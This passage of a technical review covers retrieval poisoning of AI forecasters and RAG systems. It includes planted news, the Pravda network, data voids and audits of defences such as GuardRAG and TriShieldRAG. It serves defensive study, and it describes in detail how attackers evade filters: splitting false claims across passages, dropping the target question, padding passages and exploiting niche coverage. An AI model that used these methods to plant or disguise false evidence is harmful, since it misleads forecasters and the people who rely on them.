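The choice of model mattered even more. Across all the attacks, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described some of the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. Claude models can still be misled when forecasting, however. In Zhang and Stadie's study, a single invented article reversed 75% of the stock forecasts it opposed when the forecaster ran on Claude Sonnet 5. A single article shows no pattern of coordination, and an unfamiliar product may arouse more suspicion than a news event.

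An attacker can also split a claim across several documents so that none makes the whole case for it. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread a false answer over five short passages, each about 80% harmless. They tested 108 combinations of models, search methods and databases. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack's success rate by an estimated 8 percentage points, because more of the planted passages reached the model together.

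The attack's success rate also rose by about 11 points when the attacker planted passages in two databases instead of one, and fell by 8 points when the system had a second database. Both databases held the same original documents, so these results probably reflect duplication more than source variety. They suggest that duplicates of genuine documents can protect a system by crowding out planted passages, and that merging duplicates could remove this protection.

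Pereira and colleagues conclude that the passages are hard to detect one at a time, because their scoring system classified most of the text as normal. But the score depends heavily on whether a sentence states the false answer, so passages designed to state it less openly were bound to be classified as normal more often. The researchers didn't test a clustering filter.

An operator could group articles by the event or claim they support, rather than by their wording, to handle both varied and divided stories. Four articles that depend on the same unconfirmed fine would then count as one report. Such a group is not evidence of an attack, because real events also produce earnings stories, market stories and expert reactions.

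### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is an example of large-scale copying. It is a collection of pro-Kremlin news sites that mostly republish other people's material. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, investigated the network with the Finnish company CheckFirst. They reported hundreds of sites that have targeted more than 80 countries and regions, relying heavily on machine translation.

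In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research organisation, mapped a network of 182 domains that published about 3.6 million articles a year. Sadeghi (2026) cites those figures in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*. She previously worked at NewsGuard, where she helped audit whether chatbots repeat the network's claims.

The total averages about 54 articles a day per domain, three times the maximum possible contribution from the lowest-volume publisher on Lu and Zhang's volume-based allowlist. If their crawler had collected everything in English from a Pravda site with average output, the site could easily have made the list. Some of the sites would also pass an age check, because the network has been spreading pro-Kremlin content since 2014.

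VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its investigators linked several of the sites through a shared server address, similar page code and common outgoing links. A blocklist entry for news-pravda.com would also cover the French edition at fr.news-pravda.com, but it would miss dnr-news.com and crimea-news.com, the latter of which DFRLab identifies as the network's first version.

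A filter that compares wording misses translated copies, because a French article and its German translation share almost no shingles. To catch these copies, an operator would have to translate the articles into one language first or use embeddings that work across languages.

The network's material also reaches sites that other people run. CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for the known domains and found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. A forecaster that retrieved a Pravda article and a Wikipedia page citing it would get the same claim from two unrelated domains, although it came from one source. The filter would have to follow the page's citations, as well as compare the texts, to count the claim only once.

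## What filtering costs on questions with little coverage

All the filters described so far remove some genuine articles. If forty outlets report an interest-rate decision, a forecaster can lose ten of those reports without missing a fact. On a niche question, only a few small, local or foreign-language outlets may have published anything, and losing two articles can leave the forecaster with no useful news.

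### Measuring coverage

An operator can measure the loss with three numbers, calculated on an archive that contains no planted articles:

1. The share of useful articles that survive the filter.
2. The share of questions for which no useful article survives.
3. The change in the Brier score on those questions when the filter is on.

The first two require a definition of "useful". *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes test environments for forecasting agents, grades a question's articles by how far they would move a competent forecaster from 50/50. The scale runs from 0 (no movement) to 3 (an article essentially answers the question). Coverage is insufficient at 0, partial at 1, and sufficient at 2 or 3. An operator could grade each question's articles before and after filtering and count the questions that lose their "sufficient" grade. The grades would be misleading during an attack, because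 a planted article can appear to settle the question.

The third number depends on how much the forecaster gains from news. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that the model EF-8B was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. That gap probably overstates how much a filter would reduce accuracy, since questions whose answers already appear in the news tend to be easier.

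*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models anchored on rumours or gave recent events too much weight. An operator therefore has to rerun the forecasts with the filtered-out articles restored to find out how removing them affected accuracy.

### Why an average hides the loss

Suppose an operator tests a filter on 100 questions. Ninety-five of them have 100 genuine articles each, and the other five, which are niche, have three each, for a total of 9,515 articles. If the filter removes every article on the niche questions, its false-positive rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points, but 5% of the questions are left with no news. If the Brier score on those five worsens by 0.10, the average over all 100 worsens by 0.005, which is too small to notice in a test of this size.

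Filters also tend to remove related articles together. If three articles each have a 20% chance of passing and the chances are independent, the forecaster loses all three 51% of the time. If all three come from one unrated newspaper, a source filter accepts or rejects them as a group, so the forecaster loses all three 80% of the time, even though each article still has a 20% chance of passing.

These problems are one reason not to rely on the test in which an allowlist left accuracy on clean news unchanged. Lu and Zhang used only prediction-platform questions whose outcomes news could plausibly affect, and 334 of the 500 came from Polymarket. Their archive held only English articles, so a question covered solely by a regional paper in another language had no articles for the allowlist to remove. They also don't break the result down by how many articles each question had.

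The forecasters were also a poor test, because both underlying models, Qwen and Hermes, had better Brier scores without news in their standard set-up. Most questions resolved no, but Qwen's average forecast rose from 0.20 with no documents to 0.46 with three to five, so a filter can improve Qwen's score just by reducing the number of documents.

News did help these models tell likely events from unlikely ones. The probability that a question that resolved yes got a higher forecast than one that resolved no rose from 0.71 to 0.72 for Qwen and from 0.72 to 0.75 for Hermes. A filter could cancel that gain without visibly changing the Brier score, and Lu and Zhang don't report this probability for the allowlist.

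### How filtering changes the planted share

Losing genuine articles also makes the planted ones more prominent. Suppose a search returns *a* planted and *g* genuine articles, and the filter lets through a share *p* of the planted ones and *q* of the genuine ones. The planted share of what the forecaster reads is then roughly

ap / (ap + gq)

The table applies this to two planted articles that both pass the filter.

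| | Widely covered question | Niche question |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine articles found | 40 | 3 |
| Planted share before filtering | 5% | 40% |
| Genuine articles that survive | 80% | 20% |
| Planted share after filtering | 6% | 77% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of planted to genuine articles by p/q, so it lowers the planted share only if it removes a larger proportion of planted articles than of genuine ones. A filter that stops half of the planted articles would cut their share from 5% to 3% on the widely covered question, but raise it from 40% to 63% on the niche question.

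The formula uses averages, so it is only approximate for small numbers. If the three genuine articles survive the filter independently, the forecaster reads only planted text 51% of the time, and the average planted share is 82%. The 6% for the widely covered question is probably too low, because many forecasters read a fixed number of articles. If a forecaster reads the top ten and both planted articles are among them, they make up 20% of the evidence.

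Lu and Zhang's stricter relevance filter left 3.7 planted articles among 5 documents, compared with 4.1 among 10 in the looser version. Taken at face value, the stricter version kept 90% as many planted articles but only 22% as many genuine ones (1.3 against 5.9), so the planted share rose from 41% to 74%. In the looser version, five planted articles moved the forecast by 0.215 on average, but by 0.39 when they made up at least three-quarters of the documents.

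The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The planted share may have risen less than it seems, because the looser version could keep at most ten documents and may usually have kept fewer. In another test, Lu and Zhang had this forecaster make one forecast per document plus one without any, and they put the total at about seven. That implies about six documents, in which case 4.1 planted documents would be 68%. The reversal rate also differed little between the two versions, and the stricter one had a different prompt.

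### Curated archive or open search: a test in Iceland

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured what a trusted collection leaves out. They tested Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming accession talks.

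A Gemini model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate. The service, which also runs on Gemini models, answered each question twice, once from an archive of about 670 expert-written articles and once from open web search. Five paid students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They judged each answer as a whole and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

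| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with a flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Relevant sources, where the question was answered | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

Reviewers assessed both versions on 179 questions. On 82 of these, only the web version answered the question, and on 8 only the archive version did. In 87% of the cases where the archive version failed to answer, it reported that the archive didn't contain enough information.

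The two flag rates aren't comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and in their comments the reviewers mostly objected to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Reviewers flagged about 10% of the web sources cited, and nearly all the flags rest on one reviewer's judgement.

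A forecaster using a source list would probably lose less than the archive results suggest, because the archive's articles date from 2011 to 2013, while listed news outlets would publish current news. But a national referendum gets far more coverage than most niche questions, so the loss on those could be larger. The study involved no forecasts and no planted articles, so it shows only how much less can be answered from a trusted collection.

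The web version's prompt also included a list of trusted domains, with an instruction to prefer them. Einarsson and colleagues ran all the questions again with and without the list. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. An operator who wants to restrict what the model reads to a list has to enforce it in code.

Enforcing this list, though, would have excluded RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, and Vísir, a large news portal. Even with the list in the prompt, the two sites received 157 of the 1,183 citations. Vísir also shows why it is difficult to judge a whole domain, since all the reviewers' complaints about its trustworthiness concerned opinion pieces sent in by the public, which the site keeps in a separate section.

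The choice of sources was also unstable. The service never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers, but the same model cited it 50 times in each half of the prompt experiment, which took place a few days apart and used a different output format. Operators should therefore measure coverage with the exact configuration that will produce the forecasts.

### Planted claims where coverage is thin

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites set off a dispute about whether planted content succeeds through volume or through a lack of competing content. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard attributed this to the network flooding search results and web crawlers.

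Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, blamed data voids instead, topics on which credible sources have published little or nothing. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

| Type of question | Questions | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
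|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only on pro-Kremlin sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |

They also criticise NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

The pattern fits their explanation, but the evidence is limited because only three questions concerned well-covered claims, and Copilot produced 28 of the 34 responses that cited a Pravda site. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) likewise found only two Pravda links in 300 chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine, although 18% of the responses cited a source attributed to the Russian state. That share was 11% for neutrally worded questions, which most resemble forecasting questions, and 24% for questions that demanded support for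 a pro-Russian view.

Part of the dispute concerns training data, which matters less for a forecaster that searches the news. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and signs that language models had absorbed some of them. The two sides disagree less about retrieval than they appear to. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, also describes in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) how propaganda exploits gaps in online information. It hardly matters to an operator whether an attacker chose a gap deliberately or filled it by chance.

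Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, published a single page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page turned up in 31% of responses, and in 42% when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. Only 27% of the responses that drew on a page included a warning. One invented claim was attached to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and its page turned up in 11% of responses. This is consistent with competing coverage protecting a model, but it is a single example.

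The questions in that study mentioned the invented claims directly, which made the pages easier to find. Forecasting questions would less often match a planted article so closely. Guerra and colleagues also counted a success whenever the page's content or link appeared in the response, even if the response doubted it. For both reasons, the 31% doesn't translate into a reversal rate.

Newer chatbots handle known falsehoods fairly well. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and NPR checked the same questions on four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Lin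 and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) reports a similar result from another NewsGuard audit, in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time.

NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false claim. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That objection is fair for ordinary users but weaker for forecasters, which often face rare questions. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 claims, and the chatbots could find public rebuttals of some of them, whereas a planted article about a provincial election might have no rebuttal until after the vote.

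Language adds to the problem. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that the only rebuttal to one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found it and passed it on. A filter that admitted only English sources would have removed that page. In a NewsGuard comparison, eight of 11 chatbots were more likely to repeat falsehoods when asked in Mandarin than in English.

### One provincial election, filter by filter

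In an invented example, an AI forecaster is asked whether the governing party will win a majority in a provincial election in June. Its search returns five genuine articles and two planted ones.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| National newspaper | Overview of the campaign, five weeks old |
| Provincial daily, unrated | New poll puts the governing party short of a majority |
| Local news site, ten months old, unrated | Two opposition parties agree not to run against each other |
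| Election commission | Final list of candidates, which confirms the pact |
| Local radio station, unrated | Machine-translated report of the same poll |
| Site created after the question opened | Planted: the opposition leader has quit |
| Public blogging platform | Planted: business reacts to the leader's departure |

The three useful facts in the genuine articles are the poll, the pact and the candidate list. The next table shows what each filter would probably leave if the attacker had not tried to evade it.

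| Filter | Genuine articles kept | Useful facts kept | Planted articles kept | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
| Allowlist of large publishers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Source scores, best four articles | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Outlet must predate the question | 5 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| Low-perplexity filter | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Machine-text detector | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Fabrication judge | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
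| Duplicates counted once | 4 | 3 | 1 | 20% |

The allowlist blocks both planted articles but leaves only the old overview, which contains none of the useful facts. Adding the election commission's domain would restore the candidate list. An operator can identify such sources when the question opens by asking who runs the event, who will announce the result and which local newspapers cover the province. This takes a few minutes per question and admits far fewer unknown sites than opening the search to all sites.

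The source scores do worse than no filter. Raters have probably not covered the province's outlets, so the local reports get a low default score. The ranking here uses the priors from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, and relevance scores of 0.95 for the planted articles, 0.85 for the local reports, 0.60 for the overview and 0.50 for the candidate list. The top four are then the blog post, the overview, the candidate list and the other planted article, and the reports of the poll and the pact drop out.

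Requiring an outlet to have published before the question opened removes the new site but keeps the ten-month-old one. A minimum age of one year would also have removed the ten-month-old site, and with it the report of the pact. The blogging platform passes both rules.

The low-perplexity filter probably removes the candidate list, because official notices follow a template. It may also misjudge the local reports if the operator set its threshold on English news. The machine-text detector does best in this example, partly by luck, because the only genuine article it removes repeats the poll from the provincial daily. If the daily had also used a language model, the forecaster would lose the poll altogether. The daily could well have used one, since Russell and colleagues found machine-written text in 31% of the non-English articles from American newspapers.

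The fabrication judge removed nearly half of the recent genuine articles in Zhang and Stadie's tests, so the table assumes that it removes two of the four recent ones here, the report of the pact and the radio station's story. Such a judge might classify news of a surprise deal between rival parties as invented. Grouping articles by event merges the two reports of the poll and the two planted stories, which loses no useful facts but leaves one planted report.

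The allowlist and the machine-text detector have the same planted share, but the allowlist keeps none of the three useful facts, while the detector keeps all of them. An operator comparing filters needs both the planted share and the number of useful facts kept.

### Dropping, down-weighting and falling back to a base rate

An operator who doubts an article can drop it, give it less weight, or ignore the news on that question and use a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened.

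Suppose the governing party has won a majority in 60% of past elections, and the report of the pact, if genuine, should lower the forecast to 0.25. When an event has true probability *t*, a forecast *f* has an expected Brier score of

t(1 − t) + (f − t)²

The first term is unavoidable, so the second is the loss from a wrong forecast. Dropping a genuine report of the pact leaves the forecast at 0.60 when it should have fallen to 0.25, a loss of (0.60 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.12. Believing a false report produces the same loss, because the forecast falls to 0.25 when it should have stayed at 0.60.

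The operator can also go part of the way. Let *r* be the chance that the article is genuine, *w* the weight it gets and *d* the change it would justify if genuine, here −0.35. The expected cost is

d² [r(1 − w)² + (1 − r)w²]

This is lowest when w = r, so the best weight equals the chance that the article is genuine.

| Chance that the article is genuine | Cost of dropping it | Cost of full weight | Cost of the best weight |
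|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.011 |

When the operator is fairly sure whether an article is reliable, simply keeping or dropping it works almost as well as weighting it carefully. Weighting helps most when the operator is unsure, as with a report from an unrated local newspaper. The operator can usually drop such articles on a widely covered question and rely on other outlets, but on a niche question they may be the only evidence available.

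The hard part is estimating *r*, which depends on both the outlet and how much someone would gain by moving this particular forecast. An attacker can also increase *d* by inventing a more dramatic event, and the harm from wrongly trusting an article grows with the square of *d*. If an article would move the forecast by 0.70 instead of 0.35, wrongly trusting it does four times as much harm.

Prompting the model to discount an article is an unreliable way to weight it, because some models don't adjust for such information. It is safer to run the forecaster with and without the article and compute a weighted average of the two results in code. With a weight of 0.5, the forecasts of 0.25 and 0.60 would give 0.425.

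Lu and Zhang tested a related method, called isolate-then-aggregate, on their weaker Qwen forecaster. The model makes a separate forecast from each document, plus one from no document, and the system takes the median, so no single article can move the result very far. One planted article reversed 18% of opposed forecasts with the defence and 56% without it, while a plain re-run reversed about 12%. The method also improved the Brier score on clean news from 0.250 to 0.222.

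Taking the median was a much weaker defense against five planted articles, which reversed 52% of opposed forecasts, compared with 74% without it. An attacker controls the median once planted articles outnumber genuine ones by at least two, because the forecast made without documents counts as one more vote alongside the genuine articles. With three genuine articles, the attacker needs five planted ones. If a filter has already removed two of the genuine articles, three planted ones are enough. An operator who plans to use the median should therefore avoid filters that discard many genuine articles.

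Falling back to a base rate fully protects the forecast from planted articles, as long as the rule that triggers it doesn't count them as coverage. In Lu and Zhang's study, answering 0.15 every time would have beaten every forecaster, with or without news. That comparison slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the 15% comes from the outcomes of the same questions, which nobody knew in advance. Market prices did better still, with a Brier score of 0.074 against 0.127 for the base rate, but a niche question may have no active market, and an attacker might also move the price by trading.

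Stronger forecasters can lose more accuracy from a fallback. Search improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score by 0.031 on questions from prediction markets. If the gain were the same on niche questions and the system fell back to forecasting without search on 5% of all questions, its overall score would worsen by about 0.0016. The loss could be larger, because a model's training gives it less information about a provincial election than about a national one.

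Chatbot developers have mostly done the opposite and made their systems answer everything. The Decoder reports that the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later, after they had gained web search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. A system that never declines has to answer from whatever it finds, though other changes to the chatbots may also have contributed to the rise.

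A forecaster can decline a question by returning the base rate, as long as it reports doing so. A forecast of 0.60 based on twenty articles looks the same as one based on none, so the operator should publish the number of useful articles that passed screening alongside the probability.

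## Setting thresholds, testing filters and combining them against an attacker who knows them

Operators often set a filter's threshold so that it rejects a fixed share of genuine news, such as 5%, without considering how much harm results from rejecting a genuine article or admitting a fake one. An operator who can estimate those harms can derive the threshold from them.

### A threshold based on costs

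Let p be the probability that an article is planted, and let R be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrong removal. If a wrong removal costs 1, a miss costs R. Keeping the article has an expected cost of pR, because it is a mistake only if the article is planted. Removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is therefore cheaper when pR > 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + R)

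With R = 9, letting through one planted article does as much harm as removing nine genuine ones, so the operator should remove any article that has more than a 10% chance of being planted. At exactly 10%, removing and keeping articles do equal harm, because ten such articles include, on average, one planted article and nine genuine ones.

R depends on how much other coverage the same news gets. Suppose a report would move the forecast by 0.30. If the report is false and the forecaster believes it, the squared error is 0.30² = 0.09. If the report is genuine and the filter removes it, other outlets may carry most of the same news and leave the forecast only 0.10 short, for a squared error of 0.01. R is then 0.09/0.01 = 9. On a niche question with no other coverage, the forecast would be 0.30 short, so R would be 1 and the threshold 50%.

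Kumar and Sahaym take the rule from earlier work on cost-sensitive classification. They found that none of the published defences they reviewed sets its threshold according to the harm a mistake would do. Because the rule is applied to one article at a time, it can't catch a false claim spread over several articles that each look harmless.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the articles a filter rates at 10% are planted. A perplexity of 4 isn't a probability, and a language model's "90% sure" may not be calibrated. An operator can convert scores into calibrated probabilities by running the filter on labelled articles and measuring what share at each score are planted.

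The result holds only where planted articles are as common as they were among the labelled ones. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their own filter on a set of passages, 34% of them planted. At that rate, a score of 0.5 means the evidence has raised the odds that a passage was planted from 0.52 to 1, a factor of 1.9. If only 1 in 500 articles were planted, the same evidence would raise the odds from 0.0020 to 0.0038, a probability of 0.4%. An operator who still read the score as a 50% probability would remove the article at almost any R.

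### An audit of published evaluations

Published miss rates are a poor basis for such estimates because many come from tests using planted text that is easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to its falsehood. In their October 2026 audit, Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieval systems.

| Planted text in the evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained the target question word for word | 8 |
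| Had a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Had neither the question nor such a cue | 2 |
| Impossible to tell from what was published | 6 |

Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, and only one gave a ranking measure such as the AUROC.

The table shows the share of planted passages that several filters missed, on questions drawn from Google searches. The first row is included because the program released with PoisonedRAG puts the target question in front of every passage it plants. Kumar and Sahaym tested how much this matters by deleting the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changing nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them.

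| Filter | Missed with the question | Missed without it | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only for the question | 0% | 88% | 2% to 3% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6% to 7% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 3% to 12% |
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| High-perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Kumar and Sahaym included the first filter to show how little a filter needs to do to get a perfect result on this text, not as a serious defence. RAGuard, which looks for unusual perplexity in parts of a passage and unusual similarity to the question, lost most of its apparent ability. RAGDefender and TrustRAG did better because they look for passages that resemble one another, and each question still had five similar passages.

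In a medical collection, length distinguished the planted passages, which had about 40 words, from nearly all the genuine ones, which were longer. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to a normal length with a meaningless shuffle of words from genuine text. After this, the share that TrustRAG's clustering stage missed rose from 0% to 83%.

A filter can also have a low miss rate and still be useless. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five search results, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter returned no evidence for 84. This stopped the attack but would have left a forecaster with nothing to read on those questions.

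Planted news doesn't have these flaws. The articles that Lu and Zhang planted were full-length reports that never mentioned the forecasting question. A filter that relies on short length or on mentions of the question would probably do much worse on these articles.

### How the ranking can survive when the decision fails

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three genuine articles score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and two planted ones score 0.97 and 0.99. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. If the attacker edits the planted articles so that they score 0.10 and 0.20, they still rank above every genuine one, so the AUROC is still 1, but both now pass the filter.

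Something similar happened with Kumar and Sahaym's own filter on the padded medical passages. Its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. With the threshold reset to remove 5% of genuine passages, it would have missed 32%. The filter had learned to score short passages as suspicious, so padding the planted passages lowered their scores, but not enough to mix them fully with the genuine ones.

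They call this calibration collapse, and an operator can partly repair it by moving the threshold. In a related test, setting the threshold from the scores of genuine passages cut the miss rate from 98% to 75% but raised the false-positive rate by 1.5 percentage points. In the other kind of failure, signal collapse, the ranking fails too. After Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the length cue, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, so moving the threshold can't help.

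Planted text that is too easy to detect creates a different problem, because it scores near 1 while genuine text scores near 0, and every reasonable threshold then gives the same decisions. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, a threshold of 0.5, the cost-based threshold and a version adjusted for each source's record gave the same decision on every passage. Five of those 12 are weak evidence of this problem because R was 1, which makes the cost-based threshold 0.5 anyway. In two tests where the scores were more spread out, the cost-based threshold reduced the total cost of mistakes by 38% and 44%.

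The audit has weaknesses, most of which Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge. They generated the planted text for three of the four collections themselves, using published templates. They also rewrote seven of the defences from their descriptions, though they ran the released versions of two of those too. Most of the results come from 40 questions, one search method and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, which is small for this field. The two cues predicted which collections would look easy, but they gave the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons.

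The filter in the most striking example, which had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the passages it should have caught, was the auditors' own and not a published one. A different type of model trained on the same features missed none of those passages. The example shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. None of the collections contained news, and the audit didn't test forecasts.

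### Testing a filter before relying on it

An operator can apply the audit's lessons to news. Tests of a news filter should compare it with simple checks of length and shared wording, because a filter that can't beat them hasn't been shown to add anything. The tests should also report both error rates at the threshold the operator will use.

That threshold needs a large sample of genuine articles. If the operator sets a 5% false-positive rate using 200 articles, the rate on new articles could easily be from 2% to 8%. In the audit, a defence called DRS was meant to remove 1% of genuine passages but removed 10%.

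Anyone testing a filter against an adaptive attacker has to check that the changed article still works as an attack. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both cues from the medical passages, their filter missed every planted passage that the search returned, but the search returned only 18% of them, so the attack got through 18% of the time. The operator of a forecaster should also measure whether the changed article still moves the forecast, since changes that evade a filter can make an article less persuasive.

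### The results for GuardRAG

Jiao and colleagues also published in October 2026, and their results for GuardRAG look far better than the audit's. With five planted passages per question, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 23% to 40% of the time without a defence, 30% to 37% with the best of three rival defences, and 0% to 8% with GuardRAG. On the older Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded 77% to 87% of the time without a defence and 2% to 8% with GuardRAG.

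These results don't seem to depend on finding the question in the planted passages, because the ones Jiao and colleagues print don't contain it. GuardRAG relies on the planted passages being similar to one another. In 896 of 900 cases, they were closer to each other on average than to the genuine passages. They are similar partly because the attack uses five passages that all assert the same short false answer.

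Genuine passages can be just as similar. In one example, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages gave the wrong county and four genuine ones gave the right one. GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and deleted it, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The language model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but a forecaster couldn't rely on its training for a question about last week's events.

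GuardRAG removed 11% of genuine passages when there was no attack and 0% to 10% during attacks. It deletes one cluster of passages, and during an attack that cluster is usually the planted one. The lower figures therefore understate how many genuine passages the filter removes when there is no attack, and most forecasting questions are never attacked.

Jiao and colleagues reported how much genuine text their filter removes, which most of the work in the audit did not. They also tested it against an attacker who could see its decisions. Someone who can only publish news can't see those decisions, so this attack would be harder to carry out against a forecaster.

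### Multiplying the evidence

An operator with several filters can combine them into one probability. Each result has a likelihood ratio, the share of planted articles that produce it divided by the share of genuine articles that do. If the results are independent, the operator multiplies the ratios:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Take an article that sets off three filters. The rates below are invented.

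| Result | Planted articles | Genuine articles | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet has no archived news from before the question opened | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Low perplexity | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Flagged by a machine-text detector | 90% | 9% | 10 |

If 1 in 500 articles is planted, the starting odds are 1/499. Multiplying these by 5 × 10 × 10 gives odds of about 1, or a probability of about 50%. With R = 9 the threshold is 10%, so the operator removes the article.

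But the last two filters both respond to predictable, machine-like prose. Suppose the detector flags every low-perplexity article. Both filters then flag 50% of planted articles and 5% of genuine ones, so their combined likelihood ratio is 10 instead of 100. The final odds are 50/499, a probability of 9%, so the operator keeps the article. Treating the two filters as independent counted the same evidence twice and reversed the decision.

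Double counting matters less on a question under attack. If four in ten retrieved articles are planted, the probability is 97% even after the correction. Double counting is most harmful on ordinary days, when it causes the operator to discard genuine news.

To avoid double counting, the operator can estimate the ratio for each combination of filter results directly from labelled articles. Three yes-or-no filters have only eight combinations. With many more filters, some combinations will be too rare to count, and the operator has to fit a statistical model or merge filters that measure the same thing.

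Passing a filter also has a likelihood ratio. In the table, 10% of planted articles and 91% of genuine ones pass the machine-text detector, a ratio of 0.11. An attacker who evades the detector therefore avoids a factor of 10 and also makes the article look safer than one the operator never checked. Its odds of being planted are 91 times lower than if the detector had flagged it. It is safer to give no credit for passing a filter that attackers can easily evade. Kumar and Sahaym limit a related effect by never letting a source's good record reduce an article's odds by more than a factor of four.

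### When layers fail together

A system called TriShieldRAG shows how badly correlated layers can fail. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe three defences in a row:

1. A text filter examines each document as it enters the collection.
2. A scorer reorders the retrieved documents by how far it trusts them.
3. Three language models from different companies answer the question, and the system compares their answers.

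The three layers together cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1% against PoisonedRAG's original passages. The researchers then left the target question out of the planted documents and gave each one a plausible title. All 500 planted documents passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On a second set of questions, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it.

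The second and third layers didn't make up for the first because they depended on the same retrieved documents. When most of those documents were false, all three language models gave the same wrong answer. Their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been most confident when the system was wrong.

Mohanty and colleagues expected the later layers to work as long as planted documents were a minority. On the first set of questions, protection failed when planted documents made up about 21% of the evidence.

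A filter adds more if it measures something the others don't. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that roughly indicate which parts of its input the answer draws on. The filter removes passages that get unusually high attention, because a few planted passages can override the rest only by having an outsized influence on the answer.

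This filter is harder to fool by changing the style of the text, but attackers who optimised their passages against it still succeeded up to 35% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the passages are planted and that at least two genuine ones support the right answer. Niche questions often don't have two such passages. The filter might also remove a genuine scoop that the forecaster needs, because a scoop should have an outsized influence on the forecast.

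### Cheap checks first

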